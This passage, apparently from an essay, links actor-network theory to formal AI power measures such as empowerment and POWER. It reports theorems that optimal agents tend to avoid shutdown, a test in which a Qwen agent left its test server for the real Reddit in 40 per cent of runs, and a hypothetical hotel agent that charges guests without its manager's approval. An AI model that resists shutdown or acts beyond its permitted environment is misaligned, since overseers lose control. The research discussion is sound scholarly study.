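Callon and Latour replied in the same volume with "Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bath School!", a pun on the University of Bath, where Collins worked. They rejected the choice between explaining science by nature and explaining it by society. They argued that building networks produces both, so sociologists should follow scientists while the facts are still unsettled, when scientists disagree and there is no single scientific authority to defer to. They added that their common vocabulary for people and things leaves open, in each case, whether the two are the same or different.

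This second reply is fair, because Collins and Yearley treated a rule of description as a theory of what things are. The argument about unsettled facts works less well for the scallops. Callon took his explanation of the empty nets from the researchers and had no way of checking it, whereas anybody can watch what a door or a speed bump does. Collins and Yearley's objection is therefore strongest when only specialists can see what a thing is doing.

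Andrew Pickering, a sociologist and historian of physics, tried to keep most of the symmetry but gave up one part of it. In *The Mangle of Practice* (1995) he describes research as a back-and-forth in which a scientist builds a machine, the machine does something unexpected, and the scientist revises the machine or the goal. Pickering calls the unexpected behaviour "resistance" and the revision "accommodation". One of his cases is Donald Glaser, who invented the bubble chamber in the early 1950s and hoped to use it to study particles in cosmic rays. The tracks in the liquid were too brief for Glaser to trigger the chamber after a cosmic ray had passed, so he took it to particle accelerators, where he could time it to the beam.

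People and materials both resist, and for Pickering this makes them alike up to a point. But Glaser, unlike the liquid, was working towards a future state of affairs that he had in mind. This distinction describes Latour's gunman better than Latour does, because a gun or a liquid can change what somebody intends without intending anything itself.

Dave Elder-Vass raises a different objection, based on critical realism, which holds that things have causal powers because of how their parts are arranged, whether or not anybody is using or describing them. In *Searching for realism, structure, and agency in Actor Network Theory* (2008), he thinks that sociologists who ignore objects can learn from Latour. But he argues that the theory has no account of how a thing's powers arise from its structure, and that this is why it can treat people and objects alike. In *Disassembling actor-network theory*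 (2015), he argues that Latour fails to distinguish a thing from our references to it, which lets Latour call himself a realist while denying that natural phenomena existed before scientists "made them up".

Elder-Vass's point counts against Latour's claim that a gun in the hand is a different gun from the one in the drawer. The gun can fire in both places, and people lock guns away because of what they could do. Critical realism also explains why a man can plan a revenge and a metal weight can't, since only the man has a brain with the right structure for planning. But if planning depends on structure, it can't be reserved for humans in advance, because a machine with the right structure would have that power too.

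### Levels of agency

Part of the confusion arises because Latour uses one word for several claims. Edwin Sayes, in *Actor–Network Theory and methodology* (2014), separated four of them. First, things are a condition of human society, because they keep relationships steady when people aren't meeting face to face, as a hotel's keys and locks do. Second, things are mediators, which change the people who use them and are themselves changed in use, like the gun. Third, things belong to moral and political life, in the modest sense that a speed bump affects how people behave, as do logic, social norms and the threat of punishment. Fourth, things bring together actors from other times and places, as the projector does.

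According to Sayes, these uses share a "minimal conception of agency", which covers anything that makes a difference to something else and implies nothing about intention, subjectivity or free will. In *A useful clarification about non-humans and ANT* (2014), Latour called Sayes's paper "very balanced", so he seems to have recognized his own view in it. David Banks, reviewing the paper for The Society Pages, complained that a theory like this can't compare one situation with another. Sayes had conceded something close to that in the paper, writing that the approach can't give a general account of how humans and nonhumans vary across times and places.

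In 2002, Rammert and his colleague Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer proposed a three-level concept of action for making such comparisons. They began from the British sociologist Anthony Giddens, who associated action with making a difference, being able to do otherwise and being able to explain oneself if asked. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer treat these as separate levels, called causality, contingency and intentionality, and say that a person or a machine may reach one without reaching the next.

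On the causal level, a cash machine and a bank clerk who hand over the same notes are doing the same thing. They differ in contingency, the ability to do otherwise. If the customer changes her mind and wants something unusual, the clerk can adapt, but the machine can offer only what is on its menu. Each level also has degrees. A causal effect may be a brief irritation or a permanent change, and contingency ranges from picking one of a few preset options to making up new ones.

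Intentionality is the most disputed of the three. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer judge it by whether words such as "goal" and "belief" serve to interpret or to control what something does, not by whether it has a conscious mind. At the low end of their scale, an observer credits the thing with a simple disposition. At the high end, a complex set of goals and beliefs steers its behaviour, and programmers have written software agents on this principle since the 1990s. People seldom act at the high end. Rammert reports an estimate that only five per cent of what people do involves intentions they have reflected on.

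Too many devices qualify at the low end. The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in 1979 that we can consistently say a thermostat believes the room is too cold. We can, but saying so adds nothing to what the wiring diagram shows. It seems safer to count something as intentional only when goals and beliefs help to produce its behaviour, which is how Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer describe the high end.

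### The hinge, the thermostat and the language-model agent

A hinge acts only at the causal level. Its effect can be large and lasting, since it may turn a wall into a doorway for a century, but it has no options to choose among.

A simple thermostat is harder to classify. It behaves differently in a cold room and a warm one, which looks like contingency, but at any given temperature it can do only one thing. Rammert has a separate five-step scale for devices, running from passive ones such as hammers, through semi-active, reactive and pro-active ones, to systems that coordinate themselves. He puts adaptive heating in the middle, among the reactive systems, and says that ordinary mechanical terms are enough to describe the lowest two or even three steps. On that reading, a thermostat barely reaches the level of contingency, if at all, and calling it an agent adds nothing to a mechanical description.

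A language-model agent is a program in which a language model receives a task, writes out steps towards it, uses tools such as a web browser, reads the results and decides what to do next. It easily reaches a high degree of contingent agency because it generates options that no programmer listed. It also meets the stricter test for intentionality, because it writes down a goal and a plan that become part of the input from which the model produces its next action. An investigator can check whether the plan matters by editing it and seeing whether the agent behaves differently, which is the sort of trial Latour requires for any actant.

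*Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper by the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton (2025, updated July 2026), describes agency as a profile of seven capacities rather than a single ranked scale. The capacities are representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning and monitoring oneself, learning from results, and doing all this without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch responds in a fixed way and has hardly any agency. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and starts itself when the floor is dusty scores low, as does a sponge larva that swims towards light and looks for a place to settle. Language-model agents score much higher, especially on planning, but people still set most of their end goals. Chai and Railton compare this to a driverless taxi, in which the passenger names the destination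 and the car works out how to get there.

A profile that rates an agent's capacities separately can show unevenness that a single ranking hides. Rammert's three levels suggest that anything that can plan also has the abilities ranked below planning, but an agent may be excellent at choosing means and have little say over ends. Neither scheme measures how much such an agent can bring about, and a highly skilled planner with no tools may achieve less than a speed bump.

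### When a device plans

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James described a way to tell aiming at something from being pulled towards it. Iron filings move towards a magnet, and Romeo moves towards Juliet. If we put a card between the filings and the magnet, the filings stay pressed against the card, but if somebody builds a wall between the lovers, Romeo finds a way round it. A thermostat is like the filings in this respect, because it keeps signalling after someone cuts its wire to the boiler. A language-model agent, by contrast, looks elsewhere for the same information when it finds that a web page is down.

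This ability would change the story of the hotel key. Suppose the manager replaces the weights with a language-model agent that can message guests and add charges to their bills. When a guest walks out with a key, the agent might send a reminder in the guest's own language. If the guest ignores it, the agent might offer a free drink or start asking new arrivals for a deposit. In Latour's version the manager and the inventor had to think of the soldered ring, but the agent can come up with the next countermove itself, and the manager may learn of it later.

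The manager may also dislike the method the agent finds. He could reject the bad plan to search guests at the door before anybody tried it, but an agent might charge a family 200 euros for taking their key to dinner before he knew that such a charge was possible. The campus engineers gave the speed bump a fixed effect, while the manager gives the agent a goal and leaves it to find the effects. The goal can then drift, as it did for the man with the gun, and change from getting the keys back to making it expensive to lose one.

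AI agents make generalised symmetry easier to follow, because a writer can say that the manager and the agent both tried something, failed and changed their plans, and mean roughly the same thing in each case. Pickering's line between people and materials fits Glaser and his liquid, but it no longer neatly separates people from everything else. People still differ from agents in that they revise their final goals, while agents mostly receive theirs. That difference seems to come from how engineers currently build agents, and it could change. Rammert's levels don't address whether any of these agents is conscious.

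But the rule also becomes less adequate as a full description. Calling both the key weight and the agent "actants" leaves out whether the thing in charge of the manager's keys will try something else when a guest gets round it, which is what he most needs to know. Callon and Latour left room for this difference when they said they did not assume people and things were the same. An analyst can begin with the same verbs for everything and then record what happens when someone blocks each actant's path. Latour would add that the agent is itself made up of a model, the manager's instructions and permission to use the billing system.

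Collins and Yearley's worry applies more strongly here than it did to doors. To find out whether a written plan guides an agent, an outsider has to change the plan and run the agent again. Outsiders can do this with models that developers publish in full. With other models, they depend on the access the company gives them, much as Callon depended on the biologists' word about the larvae.

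## How do formal AI measures put a number on an agent's power?

Formal measures of power in AI research rely on a fixed boundary between an agent, such as a robot or a program, and its environment. At each step, the agent takes one of its available actions and the environment moves from its current state to a new one. In a Markov decision process, the standard version of this model, the probability of each new state depends only on the current state and the action.

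Researchers represent a goal as a reward, a number for each state. A cleaning robot might get 1 for every step on which the floor is clean and 0 for every other step. Researchers usually discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 1 that is two steps away counts as 0.81. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest total reward on average. Only the agent acts in this model. In a model of La Villette, the piston, the oil and the other visitors would appear only as part of the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

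### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted one measure of a good situation that would suit any animal or robot. They noticed that sugar for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person all bring more options. Players of the board game Othello had made a similar discovery when they began to prefer positions that left them more moves. Counting moves is too crude in general, because several actions may have the same result. So Klyubin and colleagues borrowed a tool from the theory of communication. They treated the agent's actions as a message and its own sensors as the receiver, and asked how much of the message could get through:

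$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n_t;\, O_{t+n})$$

Here $A^n_t$ is a sequence of $n$ actions starting at time $t$, and $O_{t+n}$ is what the agent observes after the last one. $I$ is their mutual information, the amount, measured in bits, by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. One bit is enough to answer a question with two equally likely answers. The maximum is taken over every possible way of choosing the actions, $p(a^n)$, so the result is the capacity of the channel from actions to observations. Empowerment therefore measures what the agent could do if it were free to choose any actions, regardless of what it tends to do.

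When every action has one certain result, empowerment simplifies to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can reach (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013, *Empowerment – an Introduction*).

Suppose an agent on a square grid can stay where it is or move one cell up, down, left or right. A move into a wall leaves it in place, and its sensors report its exact position. In an open cell, the five actions lead to five different cells, so its one-step empowerment is $\log_2 5$, or about 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves hit walls, so the agent can reach only three cells and its empowerment is 1.58 bits. In a dead end, it can only stay or go back, which gives 1 bit. Over two steps, the agent in the open has 25 possible sequences of actions but can reach only 13 cells, so its two-step empowerment is 3.70 bits.

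Movement that the agent doesn't influence adds nothing to its empowerment. If a strong wind blew the agent to a random neighbouring cell whatever it did, its empowerment would be zero, because its position would reveal nothing about its choice. When actions influence the outcome but don't fully determine it, researchers find the capacity with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which adjusts the probability of each action until the information stops rising. A light switch that always works carries 1 bit, while one that does the opposite of what its user chose one time in ten carries only 0.53 bits. A switch that always does the opposite also carries 1 bit, because anyone who sees the light can tell which way the user pressed it.

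The choice of observations matters as much as the choice of actions. Klyubin and colleagues deliberately excluded effects that only an outsider might see. A neurosurgeon may know that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive any effect, it adds nothing to your empowerment. If the grid agent's sensors reported only its row, its empowerment in an open cell would fall from 2.32 bits to 1.58. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that move continuously, using a matrix called the sensor to select which parts of the future state count, such as a robot's position but not its speed.

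### POWER

Empowerment doesn't refer to goals at all. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put goals at the centre of their own measure. They wanted to clarify a dispute about whether highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power, as Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom had argued, or whether people only feared this because they imagined machines as human. They defined POWER as

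$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

To calculate it, someone first chooses $\mathcal D$, a probability distribution over reward functions, which is in effect a list of possible goals with a weight for each. For each reward function $R$, $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns starting from state $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the starting state, because the agent had no control over where it began, and then takes a weighted average over the goals. The factor in front turns this total into something like a reward per step and stops it from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

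Suppose the agent can move to any one of $n$ end states, where it must then stay, and that each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The best choice is the state with the highest reward, $m$. The agent then collects $m$ on every later step, for a discounted total of $\gamma m + \gamma^2 m + \dots = \gamma m/(1-\gamma)$. POWER multiplies this total by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which gives $m$, and averages the result over the random rewards. The chance that all $n$ rewards fall below some value $x$ is $x^n$, so the average of $m$ is $\int_0^1 (1-x^n)\,dx = n/(n+1)$.

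| End states to choose from | POWER | One-step empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.58 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 3.17 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 6.63 |

An agent with no choice has a POWER of 0.5, because the one state it can reach still satisfies some goals by chance. As an agent gains options, each extra one soon adds very little to its POWER, while its empowerment keeps growing.

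POWER and empowerment also treat time differently. Turner and colleagues proved that if an agent can move between two states in one step, in either direction and with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then the POWER of the two states differs by at most $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a corner of the grid and the cell next to it differ by at most 0.01, because an agent that plans far ahead can walk out of the corner. One-step empowerment is 2 bits in that neighbouring cell and 1.58 bits in the corner. A longer horizon would shrink the gap, but someone has to choose it, and Turner and colleagues gave an example where empowerment alternates forever between one value for odd numbers of steps and another for even numbers.

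POWER also awkwardly assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. Turner and colleagues pointed out that some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, yet nobody would say you have the power to win the lottery. Their second version therefore uses the best policy the agent knows. In their example, two of the five end states can each be reached only by one particular action among an astronomical number. With random rewards and a long horizon, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2, one that knows how to reach three end states scores 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five scores 5/6.

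### Do optimal agents keep their options open?

Turner and colleagues mainly wanted to show what optimal agents tend to do. In their small example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. It can't leave either room once inside. It can settle in either of two states in the right-hand room, but in only one in the left-hand room. If a reward function makes going left the best choice, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of matching states on the right makes going right the best choice. At least as many reward functions therefore favour going right as favour going left.

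The general theorem applies when the futures open to the agent after one action include a copy of those open to it after another, meaning the same pattern with some pairs of states swapped. The agent must also be unable to reach either set of futures any other way. Under these conditions, for any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour the action with more options as favour the other.

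A related result covers agents that care only about their long-run average reward. For most rearrangements, such an agent doesn't settle in any given state where it could stay for ever, provided it could settle in at least two others. Modellers often represent shutdown as a state that the agent can't leave, so these agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later raised the guaranteed share of rearrangements that favour avoiding shutdown in the two-room example from at least half to at least three quarters, because shutdown is only one of the four states where the agent can settle.

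An optimal agent can be more likely to take an action that brings less POWER. In one of Turner and colleagues' counterexamples, one route leads to a choice of three end states and has a POWER of 3/4. Another leads more directly to two of the same three and has a POWER of 2/3. With random rewards, the best end state is one of those two in two cases out of three, so the agent usually takes the route with less POWER.

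These theorems hold for optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that learned policies are rarely optimal, and Turner has since called the focus on optimal policies misleading. Turner and Tadepalli dropped the optimality requirement, and their version covers any decision procedure that a change of goal can easily redirect, including agents that settle for a good enough result.

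Training doesn't choose an agent's goal by shuffling rewards, so Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, considered all the goals that would have produced the same behaviour during training. In the game CoinRun, for instance, the coin always lay at the end of the level in training, so an agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants to reach the end act alike until someone moves the coin. Krakovna and Kramar then imagined the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, but can't reach any state it saw in training. If it discounts the future little enough and can reach $n$ states to which it can keep returning, at least $n/(n+1)$ of these goals lead it to avoid shutdown. This fraction matches the one in the POWER example because both are the chance that a particular one of $n+1$ random numbers is not the highest.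 The result assumes that training picks one of the compatible goals at random, which is one of the assumptions Krakovna and Kramar wanted others to examine.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, rejects this sort of counting. He replaces the shutdown state in the two-room example with a large cluster of states called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Accepting this implies that agents are easy to make harmless, while objecting that a sensible agent would see Dreamland as just another form of shutdown means giving up state counts as a guide to behaviour. The result therefore depends heavily on how finely the modeller divides the world into states.

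Thorstad also argues that rearranged rewards reveal little about any actual agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and the fact that someone could swap the two numbers doesn't make him likely to rob her. The objection is fair, since Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't explain how an agent gets its goals, and Krakovna and Kramar only made an assumption about this. But their weaker point still holds, that designers who know nothing about what an agent learned to want shouldn't expect it to accept being switched off.

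It is less well established that agents would take power from people than that they would avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense, and said they didn't yet understand formally when seeking POWER disempowers anyone else. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a more general version of the idea that agents would seek power, but thinks it is more likely to predict their behavior when they have a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power.

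### Measuring language-model agents

A grid has a short list of states, but a language-model agent reads web pages and error messages, which can describe the same situation in many ways. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces a method for such agents called EELMA. It extracts from logs what the agent saw, what it did next and what it saw some steps later. A neural network turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same situation end up close together. EELMA then learns to tell the real later observation from unrelated ones, both with and without knowing the action. The average improvement from knowing the action is the estimate of the agent's influence.

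Song and colleagues calculate effective empowerment from the actions an agent actually took, so their formula leaves out the maximum in Klyubin's. It measures the influence the agent exercised rather than the influence available to it. In text versions of a grid game and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate the true values directly, their estimates ranked states much as the true values did, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. When they stopped an agent from reasoning in writing before it acted, its effective empowerment in the grid game fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01.

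They then tested it on WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, using models that are now well out of date. On three of the four kinds of site, models with higher effective empowerment also did better at their tasks. This relationship did not appear on shopping sites, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site. When all the sites were pooled, the correlation was only 0.39, though measures of variety in the agent's behaviour had even weaker correlations.

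One experiment removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. Mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure reflects approximations in the method, but the gap is clear. A monitor based on this measure could flag the moment when an agent gains access to something important, even if nobody had listed logging in as a warning sign.

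An agent can score high on such a measure while failing its tasks. The model Qwen did so on a copy of Reddit because in 40 per cent of its runs it left the test server for outside sites such as the real Reddit. That score is misleading as a measure of skill at the task, but useful to someone watching for agents that leave their test environment. The high scores in one customer-service test are harder to defend. Every model nearly always failed, and the smallest models scored highest because they made up invalid commands and received a wide variety of error messages.

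### Human power as a goal for AI

The same mathematics can measure the power of the person an AI system works for. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant to write only what the programmer would very probably have typed anyway. The assistant learns from completions that stop before their probability, as estimated by a language model, falls below a threshold. Predictable code involves few decisions, so automating it leaves the programmer more time for the important design decisions. The assistant doesn't have to guess what the programmer is trying to build.

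Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a more ambitious version, in which an AI system's whole objective is to increase people's power. They give the details in a later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). They object that empowerment has no clear connection with achieving goals, so they measure an individual's power as

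$$I_h(s)=\log_2 \sum_{g} C_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

where $C_h(s,g)$ is the discounted chance that person $h$ would achieve goal $g$ from state $s$ if they tried. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting $\zeta$ to 2, which favours reliable options. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, counting only those outcomes. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes of its own, has a half chance of reaching any of four. The four squared chances add up to 1, so this person has 0 bits.

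When Heitzig and Potham combine these scores across a population, a gain for a weak person counts for more than the same gain for a strong one, and adding an all-powerful person changes nothing. The AI system does not try to learn what anyone wants, but it needs a model of the world, a set of possible goals and a model of how people behave when they pursue each goal, including their mistakes. Heitzig and Potham argue that such a system would follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes, but they base this on stylized situations and leave empirical tests to a companion paper.

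*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a case where maximizing a person's empowerment leads an assistant to make a bad choice. The person has four possible goals and three steps in which to reach one. The assistant can give them seven switches that affect nothing they care about, or it can freeze the switches and let them move towards their goals. With the switches, the person can flip one of seven or do nothing at each step, which gives 3 bits per step, or 9 bits of empowerment in total. If they can move towards their goals instead, they can reach any one of the four at any of the three steps, or reach none, which gives 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximized the person's empowerment would therefore give them the useless switches.

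They also proved that the two kinds of measure are related. If no outcome satisfies two goals at once, a person who can reliably achieve any of many goals must have at least a certain amount of empowerment, but a person with plenty of empowerment may be unable to achieve any goal. The two measures are linked by a third quantity, which is how much an observer could learn about the person's goal by watching what happens. In 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with 50 states, empowerment and this third quantity were highest in the same state only 57.8 per cent of the time. Every outcome in the simulation was a possible goal, so the agreement could be much lower in environments where some outcomes matter to no goal.

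### What the numbers are for, and what they need

Researchers keep using such measures because a fixed agent makes the calculation possible. They can calculate the number exactly in a small world and estimate it from logs in a large one. They can also compare designs. Klyubin and colleagues kept an agent's movements fixed and used simulated evolution to search for the sensor arrangement that gave it the most empowerment. Latour's description of the door contains much that such a measure leaves out, but researchers can't use it to rank two door-closers. Engineers can also train a system to raise the number, as Ellis and colleagues did with an approximation to empowerment. In their introduction to empowerment, Salge and colleagues warn that an agent trained to maximize it won't seek out the state its owner wants if that state offers few options.

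To calculate an agent's power, the analyst must first set the agent's boundary. A robot's body provides an obvious one, but Salge and colleagues note that software needs a substitute. The analyst must also list the agent's actions. The manager's hotel-key agent could add charges to guests' bills, and a calculation that omitted this action would make it look much weaker than it was. Empowerment also requires a choice of observations and a number of steps, while POWER requires a set of goals and a discount rate.

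The measures also need a model of how everything outside the boundary responds. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which uses the environment's real behaviour, from subjective empowerment, which uses the agent's beliefs about it. A prisoner who doesn't know that the cell door is unlocked has more objective than subjective empowerment. The model is hardest to get right when the environment contains other people, because the calculation represents their cooperation as a set of fixed probabilities. Callon treats this cooperation as the source of a person's power. At St Brieuc in 1974, an analyst could have taken the delegates' promise to leave the young scallops alone as fixed and given the three biologists a high score. The fishermen's raid on the reserve would have shown that the model was wrong.

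## What happens to measured power when the agent's boundary moves?

Measured power can change when an analyst moves the agent's boundary, even if nothing else changes. A gate that two parties control together is a simple example.

Suppose an interlock, a small circuit, controls a warehouse gate. It opens the gate while it is receiving both a command from an operator on the site and an enabling signal sent over the internet by the vendor that sold the gate. Otherwise it shuts the gate. The operator and the vendor can each choose whether to send their signal, and both can see whether the gate is open.

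### Two parties and one gate

Empowerment, the most information that an agent's actions can carry into its future observations, is easy to calculate here because each action has only one possible result. If the vendor has enabled the gate, the operator can open or shut it, so the operator's empowerment is $\log_2 2$, or 1 bit. If the vendor has disabled it, the gate stays shut whatever the operator does, so the operator has 0 bits. The vendor has 1 bit while the operator is commanding the gate to open, and 0 bits otherwise.

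An analyst could also draw the boundary around both. The pair has four possible combined actions, but the gate has only two positions, so the pair's measured power is always 1 bit.

| Vendor's setting | Operator's command | Operator alone (bits) | Vendor alone (bits) | Both as one agent (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enabled | Open | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Enabled | None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Disabled | Open | 0 | 1 | 1 |
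| Disabled | None | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The separate scores don't add up to the joint score. When the vendor has enabled the gate and the operator is commanding it to open, each has 1 bit, because either of them can shut it. Adding the scores would give 2 bits for a gate that can only be open or shut. When the vendor has disabled the gate and the operator isn't commanding it to open, each has 0 bits, because neither can open it alone, although together they can still open it or keep it shut.

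The scores are most misleading when the vendor has enabled the gate and the operator isn't using it. The vendor scores 0 because the gate is already shut and changing the setting wouldn't move it. But changing the setting would take away the operator's 1 bit, which is all of the operator's power over the gate.

### When the vendor becomes part of the environment

So far the operator has known the vendor's setting. Suppose instead that the vendor tosses a coin before each attempt to decide whether to enable the gate. If a light on the control panel shows the result, the operator has 1 bit of empowerment half the time and 0 bits the other half, an average of 0.5. Without the light, the operator's empowerment falls to $\log_2(5/4)$, or about 0.32 bits.

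An open gate proves that the operator gave the command, but a gate may be shut either because the operator didn't give it or because the vendor had disabled the gate. The operator conveys the most information by giving the command 40% of the time. The gate then opens 20% of the time, so its position has 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The vendor's coin flip accounts for 0.40 bits, since it matters only when the operator gives the command, and the operator accounts for the other 0.32.

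*Empowerment*, by Salge and colleagues, gives the general rule that knowing more about the state of the world never lowers an agent's average empowerment. It also defines the least an agent needs to know to reach the highest average. For the operator, this is the vendor's setting, and knowing the weather as well would add nothing. The panel light therefore raises the operator's score without changing how the gate works.

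Ruiz-Serra and colleagues treat the other party as part of the environment when they calculate the empowerment of a person who works alongside a robot. They average over what the robot tends to do in each state. For the gate, the same step gives

$$p(\text{open}\mid a)=\sum_{v}\pi(v)\,P(\text{open}\mid a,v)$$

where $a$ is the operator's command, $v$ is the vendor's setting and $\pi(v)$ is how often the vendor chooses that setting. Nothing about the vendor except these frequencies affects the operator's score. The score would still be 0.32 if power cuts disabled the gate half the time, or if the vendor's staff disabled it half the time to put pressure on a customer who was late with a payment. An operator who wants the gate open should care about the difference, because staff can be reasoned with and power cuts can't.

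In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, each agent treats the others' actions as noise and finds the mixture of its own actions that would carry the most information. The others do the same, and the calculation repeats until no agent can raise its score by changing its own mixture alone, so the other party's behaviour doesn't have to be fixed in advance. Each agent in that model tries to influence its own future state, whereas the operator and the vendor act on a single gate, but the procedure still gives a result. Both settle on saying yes about 39 per cent of the time, and each scores about 0.24 bits. Their individual scores are low because each makes the other's influence harder to detect, although together they still have 1 bit.

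Treating other agents as noise doesn't stop power relations from forming between them. In one of that paper's simulations, a tendon joined two agents, each trying to maximize its own empowerment. Agents of unequal strength formed a dominance hierarchy, while agents of similar strength cooperated.

### An interlock with no choices

The interlock has no alternatives to choose from. Each pair of signals produces one output, so the interlock scores 0 bits.

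The interlock's score of 0 depends on treating its rule as fixed, not as normal behavior it could depart from. Empowerment ignores what an agent normally does, so if an analyst counted the interlock's signal to the motor as its action, the interlock would score 1 bit, because that signal alone moves the gate.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) makes this decision explicit by calculating empowerment over a set of behaviours that the analyst allows the agent. The interlock has 1 bit of empowerment if the set includes every possible behaviour, and 0 bits if it includes only the rule built into the circuit.

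"Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment" also defines plasticity, which is how much an agent's observations influence its actions. The paper models an agent and its environment as the same kind of object, a rule that turns a history of signals into the next signal. Swapping the labels "agent" and "environment" turns the agent's influence on its environment into the environment's influence on the agent, so an agent's plasticity always equals its environment's empowerment. In poker, for example, Alice's influence over Bob is the same quantity as Bob's responsiveness to Alice.

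The interlock's environment consists of the operator and the vendor. Its plasticity therefore equals their joint empowerment, 1 bit, which is the maximum for a device with a single on-off output. Abel and colleagues suggest that a system is an agent only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. The interlock would not count as an agent, because it can respond to its environment but not influence it.

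Suppose an electrician removes the interlock, which had no power of its own, and wires the operator's button straight to the motor. The operator then has 1 bit of power whatever the vendor does, and the vendor's power falls to 0 because the interlock is gone.

The result of removing the interlock depends on how the electrician leaves the wires. Connecting only the vendor's signal to the motor would give the vendor all the power, and connecting neither signal would leave both parties with 0 bits. The electrician could also fit a circuit that opens the gate when either party says yes. If both were saying yes, neither could shut the gate alone, so both would score 0, whereas the original interlock gave them 1 bit each in the same situation. The effect of removing the interlock is therefore undefined until somebody specifies what replaces it. Latour's test of the hinge also needs a replacement,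 and he imagined people who knock a hole in the wall and brick it up again.

Actor-network theorists look at what changes when somebody removes a thing, while empowerment depends on what else the thing could do. Removing the interlock would change a great deal, but so would removing the hinges or the electricity cable. Empowerment counts only the operator and the vendor, because only they could act differently. A device like the interlock can therefore score zero even though it determines who has power, and a reader who saw only the other two scores wouldn't know that a cheap circuit had divided the power between the operator and the vendor.

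The two tests overlap when someone can carry out the removal. Suppose the vendor's engineers can rewrite the interlock's rule from their office. They could set it to open the gate at any time, so the vendor would have 1 bit of measured power even when the operator gives no command. An analyst who listed "enable" and "disable" as the vendor's only actions would miss this. If a rewrite takes a week, any calculation with a horizon shorter than a week would also omit it.

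### The same system with different numbers

Moving a boundary also creates a problem for the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, starts with programs that learn to play Atari games. They usually shrink the screen image before processing it, and a researcher can count the shrinking as part of the program or part of the game. This choice doesn't affect how the program plays, but it changes the optimal value function, which gives the highest total reward the program can expect after each action.

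Jiang's smallest example is a learner that meets two situations equally often. One gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, but the learner can't tell them apart and predicts 0.5 every time. If the researcher describes two separate situations, the prediction is wrong in both. If the researcher treats the learner's inability to tell them apart as part of the environment, there is only one situation with a random reward, and 0.5 is exactly its average. The learner earns 0.5 on average under both descriptions, but a standard theorem guarantees at least 0.5 under the second and only −0.5 under the first.

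Jiang's solution is to rebuild the analysis from quantities that stay the same wherever an analyst draws the agent's boundary. For the gate, such a quantity would be the list of command and setting combinations that open it. Grouping the operator with the vendor doesn't change that list, and it is enough to calculate every score in the table. But the list alone doesn't determine who is powerful, because that depends on where the boundary is drawn.

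*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can measure any system's agency without first choosing a reference frame. Choosing a frame means deciding where the system's boundary lies, whether the system is the source of its own actions, whether it has a goal, and whether it adapts its actions to that goal.

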